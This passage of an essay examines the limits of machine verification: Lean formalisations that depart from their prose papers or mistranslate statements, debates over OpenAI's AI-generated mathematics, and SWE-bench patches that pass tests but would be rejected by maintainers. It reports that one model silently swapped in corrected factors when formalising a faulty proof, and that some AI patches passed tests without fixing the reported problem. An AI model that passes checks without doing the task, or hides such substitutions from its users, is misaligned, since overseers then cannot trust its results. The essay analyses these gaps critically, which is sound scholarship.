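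On the other side, the commentary later in Fefferman's text describes the alternative to A and B as a starting velocity that leads to blow-up, and mentions no force. This suggests he thought the forced and unforced questions were closely related. Perhaps in 2000 nobody expected a smooth force to help a solver much. If so, C is exactly what he intended, but he underestimated how much easier it was than the unforced question. "Loophole" is then a fair word for the gap between C and the question most researchers had in mind, though it wrongly suggests that OpenAI broke the rules. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

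The official text originally had an oversight, which an attached errata note corrects by adding that in repeating space the pressure must repeat too. Without that condition, a fluid that starts at rest with no outside force could have pressure −x/(1 − t)² at time t, which falls steadily in one direction. This pressure would accelerate the whole fluid to infinite speed at t = 1, as the infinite force did above. This would not have proved D, because the same fluid could also stay at rest, which is a smooth solution. But it meant that the equations no longer determined how the fluid would move. The errata note also mislabels its corrected version of equation 12 as equation 10.

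Someone had apparently noticed a difficulty with the force as well. An August 2010 comment on Wikipedia's *Talk:Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness* mentions a published paper whose author admitted exploiting a defect in how the official problem defined external forces. A comment on a discussion page is weak evidence, but this one predates OpenAI's proof by 16 years.

The unforced question may be settled soon. On 20 November, the day Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming blow-up with no outside force. A correct proof would refute A or B, depending on the kind of space, and would also prove C or D with a force of zero. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026) reported that the proof depended on a numerical certificate the team had not yet released,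 and that nobody outside the team had yet said they had checked that the proof's Lean statement matched the real problem.

### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

OpenAI published a paper in ordinary mathematical prose alongside the Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that Lean had not checked this paper, though a reader would naturally assume it had. An AI system that formalises a proof starts with a formal statement and uses the prose proof as a guide. It writes Lean code, submits it, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Acceptance shows that the code proves the formal statement, but not that the code follows the prose. If the prose contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from the prose.

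They demonstrate this with a school-level example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. When they asked the model to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the translation. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the faulty proof was sound.

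Two mismatches between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof have been examined in detail. One is in a lemma that bounds a function's derivatives using the derivatives of another function. To bound the first m derivatives, the paper needs m + 4 derivatives of the other function and the Lean version needs m + 5, so the Lean result is weaker.

The other mismatch is in the proof that the flow is unique. Statement C requires that no smooth solution exist, so besides constructing a flow that blows up, OpenAI has to rule out a second flow with the same start and the same force that stays smooth. The proof shows that the difference between two such flows must be zero, which requires a limit on the effect of pressure. The paper's limit depends on how large the difference is. The limit in the Lean version also depends on how steeply the difference varies, and the Lean proof derives it differently.

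Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem. The functions are smooth, so a fifth extra derivative is always available, and Lean's acceptance shows that the formal argument works with the weaker limit. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the prose proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

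This reply applies to the theorem but not to the rest of the paper. A mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's lemmas elsewhere cannot rely on Lean for it if Lean checked a different lemma. In its code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI describes the contents as formalisations of "the results presented in" its papers, which could mean the lemmas too or only the main theorems. Lei and Ren's account gives some reassurance about the written proof, because the two mathematicians worked through it and rewrote it, although they did not set out to referee it.

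Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every possible mathematical text, whether a faithful translation exists. The task is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The result doesn't rule out comparing a single paper with its formalisation, as they did with GPT-6 Astra's help.

### Mistranslated statements

Mistranslating a proof does little harm to the theorem, but mistranslating the statement means the kernel certifies a different one. The usual tests of AI provers rarely expose this weakness. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) points out that those tests supply a fixed formal statement, whereas a system that translates from ordinary language has to write the statement itself.

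A small slip in stating a famous open problem can make it trivial to prove. The twin prime conjecture is the claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Equivalently, for every number N there is a number p greater than N such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Suppose a translator writes instead that for every N there is a p such that, *if* p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime. Anyone can prove this version by choosing p = 0, because zero is never greater than N and an "if" statement is automatically true when its condition fails. The two versions differ by only one symbol, and a hurried reader could easily mistake the second for the first.

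Lean's default values cause similar trouble. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a text that defines n as the smallest number with a certain property, when no number has it. Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so a claim about a number that doesn't exist becomes a true claim about 0, and Lean accepts it.

Sometimes the statement is wrong before anyone translates it. Erdős Problem 124, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, concerns sums of powers of whole numbers. In late 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved a version of it within hours and checked the proof in Lean. Terence Tao then explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them, and that without this condition the problem followed from a known result. Aristotle had proved the version in those two papers, and the harder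 version remained unsolved.

Errors multiply when a system translates whole books. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues recount that one Lean user examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Another user found that the proved parts of an algebraic geometry text were exactly the parts already in Lean's shared library. Meta had checked the faithfulness of the translations mostly by using other AI models.

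Specification errors also occur in verified software, although they are not the most common kind of error there. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three systems whose developers had proved them correct. Each runs across several computers that exchange messages. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

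| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the verified part to the operating system and network | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, which is good evidence that proof works on what it covers. The 11 bugs in the linking code are related to specification errors, because they arose from developers' wrong assumptions about the code's surroundings, such as what happens to a message on the network. The researchers then built a tool to test where the code meets its surroundings, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

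### The regress argument

These cases suggest a general argument that verification can never be the whole of checking:

1. Verification compares an output with a specification.
2. The specification can itself be wrong, because it may not capture what people wanted.
3. Verifying the specification requires a further specification to compare it with.
4. That further specification can be wrong in the same way.
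5. Nobody can write an endless series of specifications, and a circle of specifications that check one another shows only that they agree.

So somebody has to accept at least one specification without checking it against another. In OpenAI's case, the kernel checks the code against a theorem in Lean, and readers compare that theorem with Fefferman's statement C. The next step would be to compare C with what mathematicians wanted to know, but there is no official text of that.

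To show that the chain ends in *human* judgment, the argument also needs the premise that people are the authority on what they wanted. An AI model could accept a specification too, as Meta's models did with its textbooks, but the specification is meant to capture what people wanted. If people rely on a model's opinion, they are still judging the model trustworthy, and they may judge poorly.

Most replies attack the third premise. A mathematician can test a formal statement without a second complete specification by deriving known consequences from it. The derivation of Robin's inequality from the Riemann Hypothesis was a test of this kind. For the Navier–Stokes equations, one could prove that a fluid at rest with no force on it counts as a solution under the Lean definitions. Searching for a suspiciously short proof is also useful, and would expose the faulty twin prime statement at once.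 These tests weaken the third premise, but somebody still has to judge which consequences ought to follow. Such judgments about particular cases are easier than judging a whole definition, and people make fewer mistakes in them.

Proving that two forms of a statement are equivalent is more demanding. Anyone who tried to prove that C is equivalent to the falsity of A would have shown in one line that C follows if A is false, but got stuck on the converse, because C does not require the force to be zero. The attempt would have revealed in 2000 that the forced and unforced questions differ, though not which one the prize ought to reward.

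Two teams can also write the specification separately and then try to prove that their versions agree. A disagreement shows that at least one team has misread something. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the teams can share a misreading, just as people who write separate Lean checkers can. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Teams that work from the same source can also reproduce its faults. For example, two perfect translations of C would agree with each other even though both would allow a force.

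The simplest remedy is to keep statements short enough for experts to read. This works well when a statement relies on a few definitions that many people already use, as with the Riemann Hypothesis, but nobody can give 45,000 declarations the same attention. Even a short statement protects only against misreading, and no test can show that a specification matches what people intended when they intended different things. Mathematicians had 26 years to read statement C, which is two sentences long, and the dispute arose because they wanted different things from it. Silvestre wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without an external force, Córdoba thought it natural to include a force, and Fefferman was content with a proof of any of his four statements.

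## Correct, understood, valuable: OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

A proof can be correct and answer the intended question, and mathematicians may still disagree about what they have gained from it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased AI model addressed 372 open problems. One mathematician thought that one of the results would have earned a human author an "instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics. Another said he would have binned one of the papers if it had reached him as a journal editor.

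### The release of 6 October

Each problem has its own family of manuscripts, which can include the main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

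Many of the results are partial. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. In 78 families the result is a counterexample, a single exception that disproves a general claim.

Published counts of the Lean proofs vary. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with Lean proofs. The Indian Express gives the repository's later figure of 300 main results out of 719, or about 42%. The two counts use different units, and OpenAI was adding Lean proofs as it obtained them, so they may not conflict. On either count, more than half of the collection had no machine-checked proof. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

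OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at the frontier. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) that the errors suggested too little vetting before publication. People cannot have read more than a small part of the 722 manuscripts in four days, so the total of 17 faulty proofs does not show that errors are rare.

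### Admired theorems and unreadable papers

The "instant Fields Medal" remark came from Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that he was writing about a claimed proof by OpenAI's model that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. This is weaker than the Riemann Hypothesis, which puts the real part of all the non-trivial zeros at 1/2, but mathematicians had never excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width next to the line where the real part is 1. If the result holds, the error in the standard formula for the number of primes up to x grows no faster than roughly x^(7/8), compared with x^(1/2) under the full hypothesis.

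The man who would have binned a paper was a senior colleague of Lee's who had tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and couldn't make sense of it. He and Kontorovich were probably looking at different manuscripts, and a person had edited the one about the zeta function for readability. Other critics objected to the release as a whole. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics called it a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI.

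Mathematicians had already complained about readability in September, when OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it didn't explain which parts were important, which were routine, or how its ideas might apply elsewhere. Tristan Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper". He was not a neutral judge, because he was working on a rival proof and was in a dispute with OpenAI, but he also admitted his own hurried paper was not very well written.

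None of them said the theorem was false. Gómez-Serrano reported a consensus that it was correct, because the Lean code had compiled. He also thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. Lei and Ren's rewritten version, which brought out ideas already in the manuscript, suggests he was right.

### The social-process argument of 1979

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that this sort of reading is how mathematicians come to believe theorems in the first place. Their target was the machine-checked verification of programs, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

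1. A newly written proof gives little assurance by itself, because authors and referees make mistakes.
2. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem when other people read its proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it, and use the result in their own work.
3. People do this only for proofs that they are able to read and find interesting.
4. A formal verification of a program is long, mechanical and dull, so almost nobody will read it.
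5. Formal verifications therefore cannot earn the kind of trust that theorems earn.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" cites Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which other mathematicians ignored. On this view, mathematicians still have to decide whether to believe a theorem after a journal publishes it.

The first premise is well supported where people do the checking. It is much weaker for a proof that a kernel has accepted, because the kernel checks every step, however long or tedious the proof is. The events of autumn 2026 also count against the second premise if it means that there is only one route to trust. Mathematicians accepted that OpenAI's theorem was true while complaining that they couldn't follow the proof, and experts were confident in a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that nobody had read. The argument's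 conclusion may still be true as worded, since these proofs earned trust, but not in the way theorems used to.

One reply is that this trust is inferior. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the Montreal mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority". He borrows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's idea that a proof is a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes only when compelled. Someone who merely reads the certificate has not acted as the sceptic. That is true, but mathematicians have always cited theorems whose proofs they never studied, relying on referees who were more fallible than a kernel. Friedman's point explains what a reader misses better than it justifies doubting the theorem.

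Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, offer a different defence of the 1979 paper. They argue that readers make mathematics trustworthy, so an object nobody can read has no trustworthiness. This goes too far, for the reasons just given, but their supporting comparison is useful. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five mathematicians published a short version of the argument the same day, one of them later improved it with an explicit constant, and the result entered the literature within weeks. In August the company released ten more results, all with Lean proofs. Four weeks later, people were still arguing about one of them, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes, despite its Lean proof. A critic said that it did not meet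 one of the conjecture's conditions, and others found an apparent mistake in the criticism.

The formal statement of the Connes result is only 223 lines long. But the statement files for the August results introduce 218 definitions of their own, 22 of them in the Connes file, when they could have used Mathlib's. A reader has to compare each one with its usual meaning. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, by contrast, used a statement already in the shared library. Anyone can picture points one unit apart, but very few people understand the algebras that Connes studied, so comparing those two problems doesn't isolate the effect of having human readers. The comparison does suggest a narrower version of the 1979 claim that is easier to defend, which is that a kernel can replace the social process for the steps of a proof, but people still have to read, use and correct the definitions in its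 statement before those can be trusted.

### The restatement of 2026

DeMillo and Lipton (Perlis died in 1990) returned to the subject in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a month after OpenAI's release. They call the release "industrial pollution" and reach a stronger conclusion than the 1979 paper did. They write that an unreadable machine-made proof "fails to function as a proof at all". They argue for this from the definitions a formal proof depends on, the software that checks it, and the use anyone can make of it.

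DeMillo and Lipton's example about definitions is Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 4. Euler had not thought of such shapes, and mathematicians spent another century working out which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton infer that a machine may likewise produce a flawless proof about the wrong objects.

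That can happen, but the example partly supports the other side. Anyone who wrote Euler's claim in Lean would have to define a solid, and if the definition included solids shaped like picture frames, no sound kernel would accept a proof that the answer is always 2. The failure would reveal the missing condition. But Euler could not have used Lean to find out which class of solids was worth studying, which was the more interesting part of the century's work. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure for interesting theorems, but the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a counterexample.

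Their argument about software starts from a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix. He showed that a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, can insert hidden instructions that appear nowhere in the source. Someone who trusts Lean therefore also trusts the compiler that built it and the system underneath. In 2026, they report, Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The separately written checker nanoda also accepted the disproof, although writing a second checker in another language is supposed to protect against such errors.

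This is a weakness, and a good reason to want checkers with their own proofs of soundness, such as con-leche and con-ron. But DeMillo and Lipton mistakenly include the language model's reasoning among the things a user must trust. The kernel checks a proof the same way whatever its source. They also cite OpenAI's withdrawn and revised manuscripts as evidence that the whole pipeline is fragile, without showing that Lean had accepted the faulty arguments. Human review also relies on checkers whose work would itself need checking, and the referees of the Kepler proof never became certain that it was correct.

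The argument about use is more powerful because it applies even if the statement is right and the checker is perfect. DeMillo and Lipton say a proof is valuable for the techniques and concepts that other people can take from it. If nobody can read the proof, people learn only whether it has been verified, which DeMillo and Lipton think is worth very little.

Unreadable proofs can sometimes be made readable, as the rewriting of the Navier–Stokes and unit-distance proofs showed. A more basic problem is that the argument equates the value of a proof with the value of knowing the theorem. Nobody would learn any techniques from a valid proof sealed in an envelope, but anyone who had been relying on the theorem would be glad to know it was true. How much that knowledge is worth depends on the theorem, so the argument may be right about most of OpenAI's 372 problems and wrong about a few.

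DeMillo and Lipton propose that an AI company choose one result, send a person to present it at an American Mathematical Society meeting, and let the audience ask questions. The society accepts almost any reasonable abstract for its meetings. The talk would be a good test of whether anybody at the company understands the result, but a poor test of whether the result is true. Alpöge, for example, might well have failed, because he was not yet expert in parts of his own proof when he released it.

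### Understanding as the product

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, gave the best-known statement of what a bare certificate lacks. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics and rejects the idea that progress means accumulating proved theorems. He compares that idea to the mistake of printing out the first 10,000 primes. "What we are producing is human understanding", he writes. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) takes this passage as a starting point. Collas calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work but accepts that people need them to pass understanding on.

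Thurston's example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a long computer calculation, but many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that few of them doubted it.

Thurston also described solving problems too fast for others to follow. As a young man he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other people were leaving the subject, and professors were warning students away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed that plenty of good questions remained, but he had written his papers for experts, and outsiders found the subject hard to enter. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put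 much more effort into teaching others the background and ways of thinking they needed to join him.

Terence Tao fears something similar on a larger scale. In a lecture at the California Institute of Technology on 9 October, three days after OpenAI's release, he argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. According to The Indian Express, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but are not the destination. What mathematicians learn from failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the final solution. If a machine reaches the solution first, people may never explore the other routes. He concluded that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now does active harm. Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* describes an earlier talk in which Tao divided work on a proof into generating, verifying and digesting it.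 AI and proof assistants have so far sped up the first two stages far more than the third.

More than two dozen Fields medallists had expressed the same worry in an open letter after the Navier–Stokes announcement. They warned that AI companies were using open problems as benchmarks and could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. Hindustan Times reports that over 8,000 colleagues later signed the letter.

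The historical evidence is mixed on whether solving a problem stops people from exploring it. Thurston's experience with foliations supports Tao's view that it can. But DeMillo and Lipton, who otherwise share much of Tao's concern, point out that mathematicians have long honoured second proofs. The prime number theorem, which describes roughly how common primes are among large numbers, was half a century old when Erdős and Atle Selberg found a proof using only elementary methods, and Selberg received a Fields Medal soon afterwards. Perhaps people carry on after a single result is proved, but abandon a subject when they think someone else will get to all the remaining results first. If so, results on 372 problems at once are more worrying than the same results spread over several years. OpenAI has said that it will pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by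 AI. These would help mathematicians absorb the results, but would not restore an open problem to someone who had hoped to learn from trying to solve it.

### Good as what?

Part of the disagreement about the manuscripts comes from the word "good". The British philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" works like "small" and not like "grey". A grey elephant is a grey animal, but a small elephant may not be a small animal, because whether something is small depends on what kind of thing we compare it with. Similarly, a good pianist who is also a father may be a bad father, so in Geach's view it makes no sense to ask whether he is good without saying as what.

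The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a very good certificate but hopeless as an explanation. Kontorovich was judging a theorem and Lee's colleague a journal article, so their verdicts would not have conflicted even if they had discussed the same manuscript. DeMillo and Lipton's claim that an unreadable proof is no proof depends on what counts as a proof. They think of a proof as a message from one mathematician to others, which fails if the others cannot read it. But if a proof is a derivation that a kernel can check, an unreadable one can still succeed.

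Geach's point does not tell us which standard to apply. We know what makes a good knife because knives have a purpose. Geach admitted that some nouns, such as "event", are too empty to supply a standard, and "theorem" is not much better, because people want theorems for several reasons. Knowing that something is good of its kind also doesn't tell us whether we should want it, as with a good forgery.

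Those reasons correspond to different senses of "valuable" for a theorem. A result can be *important* because it settles a question that many people care about or on which much else depends. Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI's apparent proofs address 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, but AI models ranked the problems, so the ranking is weak evidence of what mathematicians consider important.

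A result can also be *new*, in its answer or in the ideas behind it. The answer to the unit-distance problem was new, since most experts had expected the opposite, but the five mathematicians who rewrote the argument traced its crucial ideas to earlier work by other people.

A proof is *explanatory* if it shows why the result holds. For example, a kernel would accept either of two proofs that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. The first adds them one at a time. The second pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101. The second proof makes the result obvious, and its method works just as well for the numbers up to 1,000.

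*Fruitful* results lead to other results, and they don't always win prizes. David Bessis made his name as a mathematician by solving a well-known conjecture about groups of reflections. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he calls the version of himself who solved it a "social parasite" on the much better mathematician who had written two definitions, one of which was the key to the solution. It can take decades to find out whether a definition is fruitful. Even a wrong proof can be fruitful. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a fatal mistake in it eleven years later, but Appel and Haken's proof grew out of Kempe's method.

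A result's value can change while the result remains true. Six weeks after OpenAI released its theorem about zeros above 7/8, Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis made that theorem a special case. The theorem no longer adds anything to what is known about the zeta function, but it could still be fruitful if its method works for related functions that Alpöge's proof does not cover.

Finally, a result may be *useful* to someone, inside or outside mathematics, whether or not it is important. Even a famous theorem can have almost no practical use, and a result that saves an engineer a week of work may be mathematically modest.

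### When the answer comes first

People want the answers to some questions so much that a verified answer is valuable before anyone understands it. The Riemann Hypothesis is the clearest case, because mathematicians have spent more than a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true". DeMillo and Lipton play this down, saying that nobody goes through the literature removing "if" clauses and that such a theorem is valid whether or not the hypothesis is true. But if the hypothesis were false, the theorem would give no information about how the primes behave. Schoenfeld's 1976 limit on the error in counting primes was conditional for fifty years. Once the hypothesis is proved, the limit holds unconditionally, and mathematicians can use it without understanding the proof.

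The extension to Dirichlet L-functions has a similar effect on a method for recognising primes that Gary Miller published in 1976. To check a number n, a computer picks a smaller number, called a base, and uses it in a test that every prime passes. If n is not prime, it fails the test for some bases. Eric Bach later showed that, if the extended hypothesis is true, at least one of those bases is less than 2(ln n)², so trying every base up to that limit settles whether n is prime. For a number with 2,048 binary digits, the limit is about 4 million. Everyday software instead tries a few dozen random bases and accepts a tiny risk of error, and a slower method that needs no unproved hypothesis has existed since 2002. The practical gain is therefore small, even though the theorem behind it is one of the most important in mathematics.

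Knowing the answer also helps people decide what to work on. Before November 2026, a mathematician trying to prove the hypothesis risked spending years on a statement that was false, as John Littlewood believed it to be. Someone looking for a better proof no longer runs that risk.

An explanation may then follow, and work on explaining the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis began at once. The day after Alpöge's announcement, Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof as it applies to the zeta function, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. A second version, posted a day later, had 265 pages. Rubinstein aims to present the argument in the style of classical number theory. The argument centres on a single inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes. He shows that the Riemann Hypothesis follows from this inequality and two further estimates,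 which he derives from published theorems.

He reduces the inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in ordinary mathematical language, proves none of them outright, and says which facts he takes from the Lean development. This would be a serious gap in an ordinary paper, but the Lean proof has already established the theorem, so readers know that a complete argument exists, although not that the guide describes it accurately. The guide is a working draft with a list of what remains to be written. Even so, within two days a number theorist could see the outline of an argument that had begun as unexplained Lean code.

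Along with his shortened Lean proof, Luke Sernau released an edition meant to be readable, which is about four times as long.

Explanations do not always come this quickly. In 1997, 21 years after Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, another team published a simpler proof that still needed a computer to check 633 cases.

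## When the check becomes the target: software that passes its tests

Programmers seldom have a machine-checked proof that their code works, and usually rely on a test suite instead. AI companies rank their models by whether the code they write passes tests, and train them on the same kind of result. Code can pass its tests without being good, and selecting for code that passes can widen the gap between test results and quality.

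### What maintainers would accept

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of AI programming, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a reported problem that a programmer has already fixed. An AI agent (a model that can edit files and run commands by itself) receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own set of changes, called a patch. Software grades the patch with tests that the agent has not seen. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others already pass and should continue to. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks in 2024 and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

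In real projects, a patch has to do more than pass tests. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads each patch and decides whether to merge it into the main code. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a study in which four maintainers judged patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. Together they reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, covering 95 tasks. METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers, all of which the projects had already merged, and did not tell them which patches were human-written.

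The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so their decisions vary a good deal even on code that somebody once approved. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

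Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code in the project or did not fix the reported problem. The last group is the most worrying because the tests were supposed to check whether the problem was fixed. The mix differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality.

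METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt. Human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it, so the study compares AI first drafts with human work that had already been through review. METR therefore does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers also worked without the projects' automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. On the other hand, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI patches. The scores still fell by about half when METR counted any patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so fussiness over final details does not explain the result.

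METR also expressed the difference in terms of a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant satisfying the maintainers. The benchmark's tasks vary too little in length for either figure to be precise.

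### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description did not specify. In 18.8%, they checked for features that were not in the description.

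One task is to add a feature to pylint, a tool that inspects Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose because a good model kept failing them. Those errors affect 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Scores this high can also reflect memory, because the projects' code is public and ends up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called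 `edit_only` that the description did not mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

The audit is relevant to METR's study, which assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR had maintainers check failed patches for 27 tasks, and they found only one task where a valid solution had failed. That sample was small and not random, and OpenAI looked where flawed tests were most likely to be. If more good patches fail the tests than METR assumed, the 24-point difference is somewhat too large. The finding that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches does not depend on this assumption.

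OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. Some tests were too strict and some prompts were vague or misleading, so good code could fail. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete code could pass. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The two kinds of error might roughly cancel out in the total score, but nobody could tell from that score which patches were good.

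### Goodhart's law in numbers

Using a score to pick a winner creates another problem, even if the score is fair to every candidate. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) quotes Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

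Suppose that every candidate program has a true quality Q and receives a score S = Q + E, where the error E is luck, such as whether the tests happen to hit the program's bugs. Let Q and E be independent, each following the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best score among 1,000 candidates averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Q and E follow the same distribution and count equally towards the score, so the winner's quality and luck each average half of that, or about 2.3.

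| Number of candidates | Best score | Winner's quality | Winner's luck |
|---|---|---|---|
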